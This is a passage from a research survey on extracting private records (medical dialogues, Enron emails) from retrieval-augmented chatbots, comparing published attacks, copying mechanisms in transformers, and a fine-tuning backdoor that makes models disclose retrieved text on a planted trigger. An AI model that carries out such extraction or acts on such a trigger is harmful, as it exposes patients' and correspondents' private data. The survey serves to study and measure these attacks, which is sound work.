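The extraction experiments can't settle the question. In one, 250 random snippets retrieved 239 different emails at one record per query, so no single email could have dominated the results. But weaker hubs could easily have gone unnoticed. A document near the top of Pathak and Sharma's range was in the top ten for about 0.29% of queries, which on average is less than once in 250 queries. Qi and colleagues found heavy repetition when they sent random tokens to two other medical collections, with an effectiveness of 15.0% on Chinese dialogues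 and 7.5% on Vietnamese questions and answers. Hubs could have caused this repetition, but so could similar queries.

### Some record, but rarely a chosen one

A generic phrase will retrieve some record from any store that lacks a threshold, but it is a poor way to find a particular person's record. The random snippets retrieved 331 dialogues from a store of about 200,000, so a dialogue picked at random had about a 1 in 600 chance of being among them after 250 queries. They also retrieved 452 of about 500,000 emails, a chance of about 1 in 1,100 for an email picked at random.

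Sending the same phrase again does not improve these odds, because it retrieves the same records. Phrases that precede contact details narrow the search to records likely to contain them, but the attacker cannot choose whose details come back. A question that names a disease retrieves the dialogues closest to its wording, which may belong to any patient with that disease. To reliably retrieve a chosen person's dialogue, an attacker needs a query that is closer to that dialogue than to any other, and an outsider who knows nothing about the case has no dependable way to write one.

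The odds are also averages. If private stores do have hubs, a patient whose dialogue lies near the centre is more exposed to strangers' generic queries than one whose dialogue lies at the edge, even if both are equally sensitive.

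## Why the model repeats the record word for word

Once the retriever returns a patient's dialogue, the dialogue is part of the model's context, just like the user's question. The model can then copy it, even if the dialogue was not in its training data.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the text so far. If C is the context, including the retrieved records, the probability of an answer with the tokens x₁ to xₙ is

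p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | C, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

C appears in every factor, so the record can influence every word of the answer. A phone number in C can appear in the answer even if it isn't stored in the model's parameters.

Zhenting Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested this with text that was probably newer than the models' training data. (Zhisheng Qi led the team behind the 2026 benchmark.) They filled a store with 1,165 English Wikipedia articles created after November 1, 2023, and connected it to ten models. Then they sent 230 older questions that were unlikely to be about anything in the new articles, each with a request to copy out the retrieved text. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, scored about 80 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measured how closely its output matched the retrieved text.

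When the team replaced the articles with the Harry Potter books, the same model's score rose to 93, and the largest Llama 2 model's score rose from 90 to 95. The team suspects that the models had seen the books in training and found them easier to repeat. But GPT-4 also wrote new questions about the books, which made the retrieved text more relevant. Familiarity may therefore help, but the Wikipedia results show that models can copy text without it.

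Text that a model copies from its input can look memorised. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) searched the answers of three open models for Enron contact details the models might have memorised. Some of the queries contained real email headers. In the main experiment, 29% to 53% of the matches were already in the model's input, so the researchers did not count them as memorised.

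### How a transformer copies text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns attention weights that add up to 1 across the tokens so far, and passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight. A mid-sized model has about a thousand heads.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to make the model more likely to predict B next.

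Suppose the retrieved record contains "my inhaler ran out on Tuesday" and the model has so far written "my inhaler". The earlier head has already added information about the preceding word to each word's internal representation, so the representation of "ran" indicates that "inhaler" came before it. Because the current word is "inhaler", the induction head attends to words that followed "inhaler" earlier in the text. This includes the "ran" in the record, so the head raises the probability of "ran" as the next word. Once the model writes "ran", the same two heads make "out" more likely, and so on.

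Each copied word leads the model to the next one, so once copying starts, it can continue for a long stretch. Copying works even for random tokens, which means the model doesn't have to understand the text or have seen it before.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, researchers have traced the whole mechanism in two-layer models made up only of attention heads and confirmed it by switching heads off. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the review finds that the core principle still holds.

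In larger models, researchers have found heads that copy requested information from a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short statement k in a long, unrelated document and asked a question that only the statement could answer. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head gave its highest attention to that token in the statement at the moment the model wrote the same token. A head's score was the share of the statement that it copied:

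retrieval score = number of tokens in k that the head copied / number of tokens in k

Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model scored above 0.1, the team's cut-off for a retrieval head. Switching off the 50 strongest lowered every model's test score to below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. As the researchers switched off more retrieval heads, the model went from reproducing only part of the statement to making up an answer.

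In another test, closer to how a RAG chatbot works, Wu and colleagues gave a Mistral model recent news articles and asked about details in them. Switching off retrieval heads lowered the model's accuracy score by up to 23.1%, while switching off random heads made no significant difference.

Retrieval heads and induction heads overlap, but the relationship varies between models. *HeadMem* (2026) identified heads that link a question to matching words in a long text. In a Llama model, these heads had an average induction score of 0.195 on repeated random sequences, versus 0.023 for the other heads. Switching off 16 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its score on a long-text test from 82.5 to 54.4. In a Qwen model, the corresponding heads mostly attended to the matching word itself instead of the word after it.

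None of these experiments examined a chatbot's internals while it leaked a private record; they used random tokens, planted statements and news articles. The same heads probably copy a patient's dialogue, because a retrieved dialogue is ordinary text in the context and the task is the same. But the experiments don't show which heads are involved in a given leak, or why a model copies one record and summarises another.

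### Why names and numbers survive

Chatbots often make small edits to the text they leak. In one example published by Zeng and colleagues, the model corrected a misspelt word in an email but reproduced three phone numbers exactly.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, offer a possible explanation. They found two groups of heads that copy in different ways. Token heads copy one token after another. Concept heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, which the model can then express in other words or another language. The researchers switched off each group in turn while models copied or translated lists of ten words:

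| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translating into English | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops |

The table describes Llama-2-7b. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. When the team switched off 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

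A phone number is more like nonsense tokens than an English word, since it has no synonym and its digits don't follow from its meaning. The model can only reproduce it by copying the digits, whereas it can change a symptom from "can't sleep" to "insomnia" in the same answer and still be correct. This would explain how a model can reword a message and leave the phone number intact, though Feucht and colleagues did not test phone numbers.

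The model can repeat a name by either route. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 100 names into short texts and asked Qwen3-8B who each text mentioned. They found that two groups of layers in the second half of the model did nearly all the copying. When they blocked the surrounding words from attending to the name, but still let the position where the model writes its answer attend to it, the model gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell".

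That substitution requires knowledge of Orwell. A model has no information about an unknown patient beyond the record, so it can only copy the patient's name, leave it out or get it wrong.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test for retrieval heads counts only strict copying and may miss heads that help a model paraphrase. The best-studied heads therefore account for the parts of a leak that are copied exactly better than for the parts that are reworded.

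### Why chatbots copy on request

A model that can copy a record could still use it only as background for an answer. Whether it copies depends largely on how it responds to instructions. Wu and colleagues found that base models already have retrieval heads and that their chat versions use nearly the same ones. The heads' retrieval scores in a base model and in its later versions had a correlation above 0.8.

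Developers turn a base model into a chatbot partly through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses. Zhenting Qi and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models and found that tuning raised ROUGE-L by 65.76 points on average. The tuned versions averaged 81 in the main experiment, so the base versions would have averaged about 15. Tuning made the models much more likely to copy when asked, though it didn't have to teach them to copy.

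The same paper is often cited for its finding that larger models copy more, which seems to hold within a model family but not reliably across families. Llama 2 scored 80 with 7 billion parameters, 84 with 13 billion and 90 with 70 billion, and Qwen1.5 with 72 billion scored 99. But SOLAR, with 10.7 billion, scored only 46, well below both of the 7-billion-parameter models.

Model size can have the opposite effect when nobody asks for a copy. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied AI agents that hold private information about a user and talk to another agent. Smaller models often leaked more than larger ones, and reasoning models leaked more than non-reasoning models. In that setting, the model has to judge what to withhold, which is a different skill from following a request to copy text.

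Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* that Gemma-2B-IT hardly responded to copying requests. They tried three published attacks on it with four sets of medical questions, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time. Further training on medical questions also made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct copy less, with the overlap falling by about a third on average. But on one set of questions, the success rate of one attack fell from 73.2% to 39.6% while that of another rose from 36.2% to 50.0%.

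An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can make it leak records even if it wouldn't follow a request to copy them. Peng and colleagues added examples to the fine-tuning data that taught the model to disclose its context whenever a planted trigger appeared in the query. With 5% of the data altered, Gemma-2B-IT disclosed retrieved documents word for word in 94.1% of attempts on average. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested planted triggers with medical dialogues, company emails and computer code, and the attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the data. The behaviour persisted after further training on clean data. Without the trigger, the tampered models answered about as well as untampered ones, so an operator might not notice the tampering. This attack requires influence over the model before the operator installs it, which an ordinary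 user doesn't have.

### Tests on newer models

Zhisheng Qi and colleagues compared four models in their 2026 benchmark. When explicitly asked to copy the retrieved text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reproduced more of it than Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team attributes this to the OpenAI models' better instruction-following. The difference disappeared for an attack that asks ordinary questions, because the OpenAI models tended to summarise. With only four models, the comparison can't separate the effect of instruction-following from the effects of other differences, such as size.

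Zhang and colleagues examined the relationship across more models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured instruction-following with IFEval, a test that uses instructions a program can check. Models with higher IFEval scores tended to repeat retrieved records for more of the queries (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between models.

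Much of the rest may depend on how a given model responds to a specific request. The table shows how often two published attacks made each model repeat at least part of a retrieved Enron email.

| Model | Attack from Zeng and colleagues | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 4.0% |
| o4-mini | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | 98.5% |
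| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 97.3% |

An operator who tested only the first attack would conclude that DeepSeek-V3 is safe and GPT-5.1 is not, while one who tested only the second would conclude the opposite. A low score in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a differently worded request. The results also can't be applied to later models, since even two models from the same family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B, responded differently to the first attack.

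### Copying that nobody asked for

Models sometimes copy without being asked. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 questions that each named a disease without asking the model to repeat anything. In 46 cases, or 18%, the model still copied at least 20 tokens in a row from a retrieved dialogue. With random web text in place of the questions, this happened in only 12 cases. A relevant dialogue helps answer the question, so the model is more likely to reuse its wording. This is worrying for operators because real patients also ask about diseases.

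*PrivacyBench* (2025) found a similar problem in assistants that search personal documents containing secrets. Without specific privacy instructions, the assistants disclosed a secret in 15.8% of the conversations that probed for one. Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 26.56% of conversations where the user asked directly, while GPT-5-Nano averaged 6.32% overall. The benchmark counts any disclosure, even if the wording is not exact.

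Efforts to make chatbots more reliable may add to the risk. Operators want answers to be faithful, meaning that the retrieved text supports them. Zhang and colleagues compared RAG systems with different components and found that the more faithful ones also leaked more under attack. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a model that stays close to its sources is also more likely to repeat their wording.

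### How the request interferes with the search

The tests with random web snippets showed that an explicit request to copy narrows the search, but Zeng and colleagues' results for the medical dialogues show what the attacker gains from it.

| Request | Distinct dialogues retrieved | Distinct passages copied | Passages per 100 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 14 | 3 |
| Plain request to repeat | 332 | 110 | 33 |
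| Long request to override earlier instructions | 266 | 48 | 18 |

The plain request cut the number of dialogues retrieved by a quarter but increased the number of passages copied almost eightfold. The long request did worse on both measures.

A simplified calculation shows why longer requests narrow the search. Suppose that an embedding is just the average over a query's tokens. A query with s tokens of subject matter and r tokens of request then has the embedding

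e = (s·u + r·v) / (s + r)

where u is the average over the subject tokens and v the average over the request tokens. For two queries with different subjects but the same request, v cancels out when one embedding is subtracted from the other:

e₁ − e₂ = s / (s + r) × (u₁ − u₂)

With 15 subject tokens and a 5-token request, the two queries are three quarters as far apart as they would be without the request. With a 15-token request, they are only half as far apart. The closer the queries are, the more often they retrieve the same dialogues. Real embedding models are more complicated than a plain average, but the effect is similar.

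For questions about a disease, the request made less difference to the search. It retrieved 472 distinct dialogues with no request, 449 with the plain one and 438 with the long one. Copied passages rose from 56 with no request to 143 with the plain one, but only to 78 with the long one.

The long request also produced fewer copies per retrieved dialogue than the plain one, so its poor results have a second cause. In the benchmark by Zhisheng Qi and colleagues, a request of this kind had the lowest success rate of the four they compared. They suggest that openly trying to override a model's instructions often triggers its safety training.

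Zhang and colleagues found that the total leak roughly equals the share of records retrieved multiplied by the share of queries that trigger copying. For Gemini-3-flash and the first attack in the table of newer models, this product is 77%, and the measured leak was 72.3% of the maximum. They conclude that the search and the request contribute independently, but Zeng and colleagues' results show that changing the request can affect both factors. The product is still a good estimate once both factors are known.

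The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, had no consistent effect on copying in Zeng and colleagues' tests. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the number of passages copied from medical dialogues fell from 128 to 87, while the number copied from emails rose from 45 to 104.

### Length, position and number of records

Zhenting Qi and colleagues also varied how the operator divides and arranges the retrieved text. They used Mistral-Instruct-7b with the Wikipedia store and measured how much text the model copied without a break.

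With the same total amount of text, the model copied more from a few long chunks than from many short ones. For example, it copied more from a single chunk of 4,096 tokens than from eight chunks of 512. When a chunk broke off in the middle of a passage, the model tended to invent a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk. Copies were also longer when the researchers split the articles only at the ends of sentences.

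The researchers think coherent text is easier to copy. If so, storing each doctor-patient dialogue whole makes it easier to copy, because it has a natural beginning and end.

The position of the request also affected how much the model copied. The model repeated text more readily when it came directly after the request than when the model had to go back to the start of the context and repeat what came before the request. The researchers then put the request between different pairs of chunks in a set of 16. The model copied most when the request was near either end of the context and least when it was between the middle and the end. The researchers suggest this is because language models generally make poorer use of information in the middle of a long context. They present the experiment as a test of the principle rather than a realistic attack, since most RAG systems put the user's query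 last.

The two research teams seem to disagree about whether retrieving more records increases the leak. Zhenting Qi and colleagues found that the model copied more text when they increased the number of chunks from one to eight. Zeng and colleagues concluded that more records add little to the leak. The table shows their results for 250 random snippets sent to the email store, with exact copies counted by the 20-token rule and close matches by ROUGE-L.

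| Records per query | Distinct emails retrieved | Llama-7b-Chat: exact copies / close matches | GPT-3.5-turbo: exact copies / close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 75 / 79 | 118 / 121 |
| 2 | 475 | 65 / 114 | 123 / 213 |
| 4 | 921 | 69 / 127 | 101 / 240 |

The findings disagree partly because the researchers used different measures. Exact copies stayed level or fell, as Zeng and colleagues emphasise, but close matches rose by 61% for Llama and nearly doubled for GPT-3.5. Zhenting Qi and colleagues measured the length of the copied text, which can increase even if the number of copied passages does not. The experiments also used different models and kinds of text.

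On either measure, the leak grew much more slowly than the amount of private text in the context. The number of emails retrieved almost quadrupled when the setting rose from one record per query to four. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't handle that much text at once and repeated only parts of it. In the targeted tests on emails, both models disclosed fewer personal identifiers with four records per query than with one. Llama's total fell from 140 to 110, while GPT-3.5's rose from 200 to 224 with two records and then fell to 147 with four.

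## How much the experiments recovered

Most later work on this leak builds on an experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They sent 250 queries per test to GPT-3.5, each with two retrieved records, and it copied parts of stored medical dialogues in 115 answers and parts of stored emails in 116. Later attacks recovered more than half of some stores, and one recovered nearly all of a store of 1,000 dialogues. But the set-ups differed so much that a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a worse leak.

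### The founding experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Within each test, all three models received the same retrieved records, so any differences come from how readily the models copied. The first table covers the untargeted tests, in which each query combined a random web snippet with a request to copy. A run of at least 20 copied tokens counts as an exact copy, and a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 counts as a close match.

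| Store and model | Queries with exact copying | Distinct passages copied | Queries with a close match | Distinct close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, Llama-2-7b | 107 | 117 | 111 | 113 |
| Medical dialogues, Llama-2-13b | 96 | 86 | 102 | 89 |
| Medical dialogues, GPT-3.5 | 115 | 106 | 125 | 112 |
| Emails, Llama-2-7b | 54 | 55 | 73 | 112 |
| Emails, Llama-2-13b | 95 | 96 | 107 | 179 |
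| Emails, GPT-3.5 | 116 | 122 | 121 | 208 |

The paper summarizes the leak rate for Llama-2-7b and GPT-3.5 as nearly 50%. That fits GPT-3.5, which copied text word for word in 46% of its answers from each of the two stores. But Llama-2-7b did so in only 22% of its answers from the emails.

GPT-3.5's 208 close matches from the emails came from 121 answers, so many of these answers reproduced both retrieved emails. With the dialogues, 125 answers produced only 112 distinct matches, because some queries exposed the same dialogue.

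For GPT-3.5, the close matches made up 34% of the 331 dialogues that the retriever returned and 46% of the 452 emails. They made up about 0.06% of all stored dialogues and 0.04% of all stored emails. For a patient picked at random, the chance that the 250 queries would extract a close match to their dialogue was roughly 1 in 1,800.

In the targeted tests, the medical queries named diseases and the email queries used phrases that often come before contact details. For the medical store, the last column of the next table counts records about the named disease, and for the emails it counts personal identifiers.

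| Store and model | Queries with exact copying | Distinct passages copied | Information sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, Llama-2-7b | 118 | 135 | 89 records |
| Medical dialogues, Llama-2-13b | 54 | 58 | 41 records |
| Medical dialogues, GPT-3.5 | 183 | 195 | 148 records |
| Emails, Llama-2-7b | 46 | 41 | 107 identifiers |
| Emails, Llama-2-13b | 117 | 100 | 256 identifiers |
| Emails, GPT-3.5 | 129 | 106 | 205 identifiers |

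GPT-3.5 copied from a dialogue in 73% of its answers when the query named a disease. The larger Llama model copied less than half as often as the smaller one from the dialogues, but more than twice as often from the emails. The experiments recovered more identifiers than copied passages because one email can contain several identifiers, and an answer can leak a phone number without copying 20 tokens in a row.

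Each row is a single run and, as in the comparison of embedding models, the counts vary between similar runs. Llama-2-7b disclosed 107 identifiers from the emails here, but 100 and 116 in two other undefended runs. In another run, the retriever returned only 134 distinct emails and the model disclosed 12 identifiers, presumably because the phrases were different. These models clearly leaked often, but small differences between rows mean little.

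### Attacks that learn from earlier answers

Zeng and colleagues chose their queries in advance. Two attacks from 2024 instead used a second language model to write new queries based on what had already leaked, so no person had to choose them.

In *RAG-Thief*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built three small stores of 100 chunks each, from medical dialogues, Enron emails and the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel. The chatbot received three chunks per query, and the attack ran for 200 queries against each of three models, including GPT-4. With no prior knowledge of the contents, the attack recovered 51% to 54% of the medical chunks and 52% to 58% of the email chunks. An earlier attack by Zhenting Qi and colleagues, which doesn't adapt, recovered 16% to 19% in the same tests. The recovered text was almost identical to the original, and most of the differences were in punctuation.

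When the attacker knew that the store held medical dialogues, the recovery rate rose by only three or four percentage points. The type of text mattered more, since the attack recovered 69% to 73% of the novel. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a passage from a novel offers clues about the next one, while one patient's dialogue offers few clues about another's.

These stores were very small. The medical one held about 25,000 tokens, and 200 queries returning three chunks each make 600 retrievals, six times the number of chunks in the store. Random retrieval would have returned nearly all of them at least once, but about half of the medical chunks never leaked. This fits the earlier finding that similarity search tends to return the same records repeatedly.

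The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from a separate test on two commercial platforms, OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze. The researchers built their own chatbots there and loaded them with public text, so the test involved no other operator's data. They recovered 77% of the medical chunks on GPTs and 83% on Coze, despite the protections the platforms had in 2024.

Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, used a larger store of 1,000 whole medical dialogues. Llama 3.1 8B received five of them per query. A dialogue counted as leaked if the recovered text scored at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L. After 300 rounds of the attack, 56.2% of the dialogues had leaked. When the researchers let the attack run until it stopped on its own, the share reached 95.8% after 4,305 rounds. One round could take several queries, so the number of messages may have been higher than the number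 of rounds.

Retrieval limited how much leaked in this test. After 300 rounds, the retriever had returned 56.3% of the dialogues at least once, and almost all of those had leaked. In a second chatbot, which ran Phi-3.5-mini on encyclopedia text, the retriever had returned 34.5% of the store, but only 20.1% had leaked, so the model's answers left out a good part of the text it received.

At five dialogues per query, retrieving 96% of 1,000 dialogues takes at least 192 queries, and the attack needed more than twenty times as many rounds. Retrieving all the dialogues in a store of 200,000 would take 40,000 queries even if the attack never retrieved the same one twice.

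### Ordinary questions and the 2026 benchmark

IKEA, the 2025 attack that uses ordinary questions, never asks the model to copy text, so the answers are mostly paraphrases. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers tested it on about 100,000 medical dialogues and two smaller stores. The benchmark by Qi and colleagues compares IKEA with five attacks that do ask for copies.

To make the results comparable, Qi and colleagues ran all six attacks on the same four stores, which range from 1,300 Pokémon entries to 517,000 Enron emails. They used the same copying request in all five copying attacks, so any differences in those five attacks' results come from how each one steers the search.

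They score the search and the copying separately before combining them. The combined score is

combined effectiveness = distinct target records retrieved and reproduced / all records returned, counting repeats

A record counts as reproduced if its similarity to the chatbot's answer exceeds a set threshold. The researchers count reproduced records twice, once using word overlap and once using similarity of meaning, because a paraphrase can convey a diagnosis without sharing many words with the record.

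Both stages matter, so the next table scores search and copying separately. It gives results without defences for two more medical collections, one of Chinese dialogues and one of Vietnamese questions and answers. The search score is the share of returned records that were distinct, and the copying score is based on ROUGE-L.

| Attack | Chinese: search / copying | Vietnamese: search / copying |
|---|---|---|
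| Random tokens | 15.0% / 60.7% | 7.5% / 100.0% |
| DGEA | 51.0% / 53.4% | 39.5% / 99.0% |
| IKEA | 15.8% / 0.2% | 24.2% / 2.0% |

With random tokens, the model copied the Vietnamese records perfectly, but the search kept returning the same few. IKEA found more than three times as many distinct records, but the model repeated almost none of their wording.

IKEA's copying score is low partly because of how the benchmark calculates it. For the other attacks, the formula compares each retrieved record with its own part of the answer and adds up the scores. For IKEA, it compares the whole answer once with all the records joined together, but still divides by the number of records. With three records per query, a perfect copy would score only 33%. The measured scores are far below 33%, so the answers did contain little copied text.

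Zhang and colleagues found more overlap when they ran IKEA on newer models. They counted a leak when an answer contained more than half of a retrieved record's words in the same order, even if other words came between them. By this measure, 48% of IKEA's queries to Gemini-3-flash and 27% of its queries to GPT-5.1 leaked part of the Enron store. The measure may overcount, since a long answer can contain half the words of a two-line email by chance.

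The study covers six attacks and fourteen models. Of its four stores, only the Enron emails are private correspondence, while the others hold scientific, medical and financial texts. The table shows the number of distinct emails leaked as a share of the most that 200 queries could have leaked.

| Model | Attack from Zeng and colleagues | Attack from Di Maio and colleagues | IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|
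| Gemini-3-flash | 72.3% | 88.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 15.4% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 73.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | 46.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

Each figure is an average over three versions of the chatbot, two with extra components to improve the search. The attack from Di Maio and colleagues extracted the most from every model in this table, but its results ranged from 6.8% to 88.3%. RAG-Thief extracted 64.4% of the maximum from DeepSeek-V3.

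*ALDEN* presents a newer attack that estimates which topics a store covers as it runs. The researchers sent 250 queries to chatbots that received three records at a time. In a targeted test on medical dialogues with Llama-2-7b, the attack leaked 574 unique chunks, compared with 445 for the attack from Di Maio and colleagues. On the emails, 86.4% of the queries leaked at least one personal identifier, and the queries leaked 563 identifiers in total.

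The chunk counts can't be read directly as numbers of patients. In an untargeted test on the dialogues, the paper reports 1,182 leaked chunks, including repeats, from 250 queries. At three records per query, those queries could return at most 750 records. A chunk in this count therefore can't be the same as one retrieved record, and 574 unique chunks may have come from fewer than 574 dialogues.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

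Several teams have measured the attack from Zeng and colleagues, with results that look impossible to reconcile.

| Who ran the attack | Store and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 200,000 medical dialogues, Llama-2-7b | 0.06% of the store |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 1,000 medical dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% of the store |
| Zhang and colleagues | Enron emails, Gemini-3-flash | 72.3% of the possible maximum |
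| Zhang and colleagues | Enron emails, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% of the possible maximum |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from the size of the store. The count roughly tripled, from 113 close matches to 378 leaked dialogues, while the percentage rose more than six hundredfold. Di Maio and colleagues also retrieved five dialogues per query instead of two and ran 300 rounds instead of 250 queries, which gave the attack three times as many chances to reach a new dialogue.

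For the third figure, Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of records that the queries could have returned, and Qi and colleagues divide by the number actually returned, so neither result is a share of the whole store. If 200 queries returned three records each, and 360 of the 600 results were distinct and leaked, both measures would give 60%. Those 360 records would be more than a quarter of the Pokémon store but less than 0.1% of the Enron emails.

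The definition of a leaked record also differs between papers. If an answer of 400 words contains a complete record of 100 words, the balanced ROUGE-L score is 2 × 100 / 500 = 0.4, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues divide the length of the shared sequence by the length of the record alone, so the same answer scores 1 and counts as a leak. Their search also favours records that differ from one another, so an attack can reach more distinct records.

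Jiang and colleagues use "chunk recovery rate" for the share of the store that they recovered, but Zhang and colleagues use it for how completely the successful answers reproduce the retrieved text. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, RAG-Thief scores 96.4% on the Enron emails with GPT-5.1, although only 4% of its queries leaked anything.

The 2026 benchmark measures success differently, counting a query as successful if the retriever returns a target record and another language model judges the answer informative. In untargeted extraction, every record is a target, so a helpful general answer counts as a success even if it repeats nothing private.

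Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the store, model and measure stay the same. Adaptive attacks recovered more medical text than fixed queries in the studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Di Maio and colleagues, but each team was testing its own attack. Zhang and colleagues compared six attacks, none of them their own, and found a less consistent pattern. In their test of GPT-5.1 with the emails, the fixed queries from Zeng and colleagues leaked 69.5% of the maximum, while the adaptive attack RAG-Thief leaked only 3.3%.

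### Did the text come from the store or from training?

A model's training data might have included the Enron emails or the medical dialogues, but memorization is unlikely to explain the main results. Zeng and colleagues counted only matches with the retrieved records, and a model reciting from memory would be unlikely to produce those two emails out of 500,000. The earlier test with new Wikipedia articles showed that models can copy text that was probably not in their training data.

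Zeng and colleagues also tested whether retrieval changes how much a model reveals from its training data. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older model trained partly on the Enron emails. In one test, they sent it 5,000 phrases that often come before contact details, without asking for copies, and counted the items it recalled from training. In another, they gave it the first 100 tokens of 1,000 training texts and counted how often it continued them closely.

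| Text added to the query | Email addresses recalled | Phone numbers recalled | Training texts continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 211 |
| Instruction to protect sensitive data | 252 | 7 | 203 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 33 |

Unrelated retrieved text reduced the number of email addresses recalled from 245 to 2. But random characters also reduced it to 62, so part of the effect may come from putting any other text in front of the query.

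The last row shows a limit of this apparent protection. When the store held another organisation's emails, the model recalled few addresses from training, but it disclosed 20 email addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses from the store. Contact details in the retrieved text leaked in place of memorised ones, so an operator gains nothing if the store is just as private as the training data.

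In November 2026, Khaderi and colleagues extended this test from single queries to conversations of ten messages. They used three larger models, also trained on the Enron emails, with a Wikipedia store that contained none of the contact details they were looking for. The table gives the average number of real contact details disclosed per conversation. With a cleared history, the model received only the latest message and any retrieved text, while with a full history it also received everything earlier in the conversation.

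| Model | No retrieval: cleared / full history | Retrieval: cleared / full history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 / 0.91 | 0.13 / 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 / 1.57 | 0.33 / 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74% to 83% when the researchers cleared the history, but by only 26% to 38% when they kept it. With retrieval on, keeping the history raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9. Without retrieval, the history had no consistent effect. Keeping only the most recent exchange led to about as much disclosure as keeping the full history.

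The researchers also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With a cleared history, the random passages reproduced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction, so most of it came from adding text, whatever its content. With a full history, they reproduced 47% to 78%, but the results were too noisy to separate the effect of added text from that of relevant text.

The study also shows how easily auditors can mistake text copied from the input for memorized training data. In the main experiment, 29% to 53% of the apparent training leaks were already in the model's input. Nearly all of these were addresses the researchers had put in the opening message. In another experiment, whose messages contained no real addresses, the share was about 0.1%.

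Some of the remaining matches aren't memories either, because many Enron addresses follow a standard pattern and can be constructed from an employee's name. With retrieval and a full history, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have come from names visible in the conversation. When Khaderi and colleagues removed such addresses from all the counts, keeping the history still raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.4.

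All three models were base models without chat training, so the figures may not apply to a commercial chatbot. The figures also concern only training data. Clearing the history might reduce how much training data a model reproduces, but a single query can still retrieve a patient's dialogue.

### How far the results apply to real chatbots

Researchers took these measurements on test systems they built themselves, mostly with public data. *ALDEN* includes one redacted answer labelled as coming from a real clinic's system, but a single example can't show how often such leaks happen. A real operator might also remove names before indexing, restrict who can use the chatbot or store only selected dialogues.

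The highest recovery rates come from the smallest stores. Di Maio and colleagues also chose their 1,000 dialogues to avoid overlapping content. A hospital's archive would contain many similar complaints, and each search returns only a few results, so an attacker might need more queries to reach each new dialogue.

The models in the original experiment are out of date, but Zhang and colleagues' results give no reason to think that newer models are generally safer. By their formula, GPT-3.5's 208 close matches from the emails would be 42% of the possible maximum. The same attack reached 69.5% with GPT-5.1 and 72.3% with Gemini-3-flash, although the two studies define a leak differently. Developers have since released successors to both newer models, which may behave differently.

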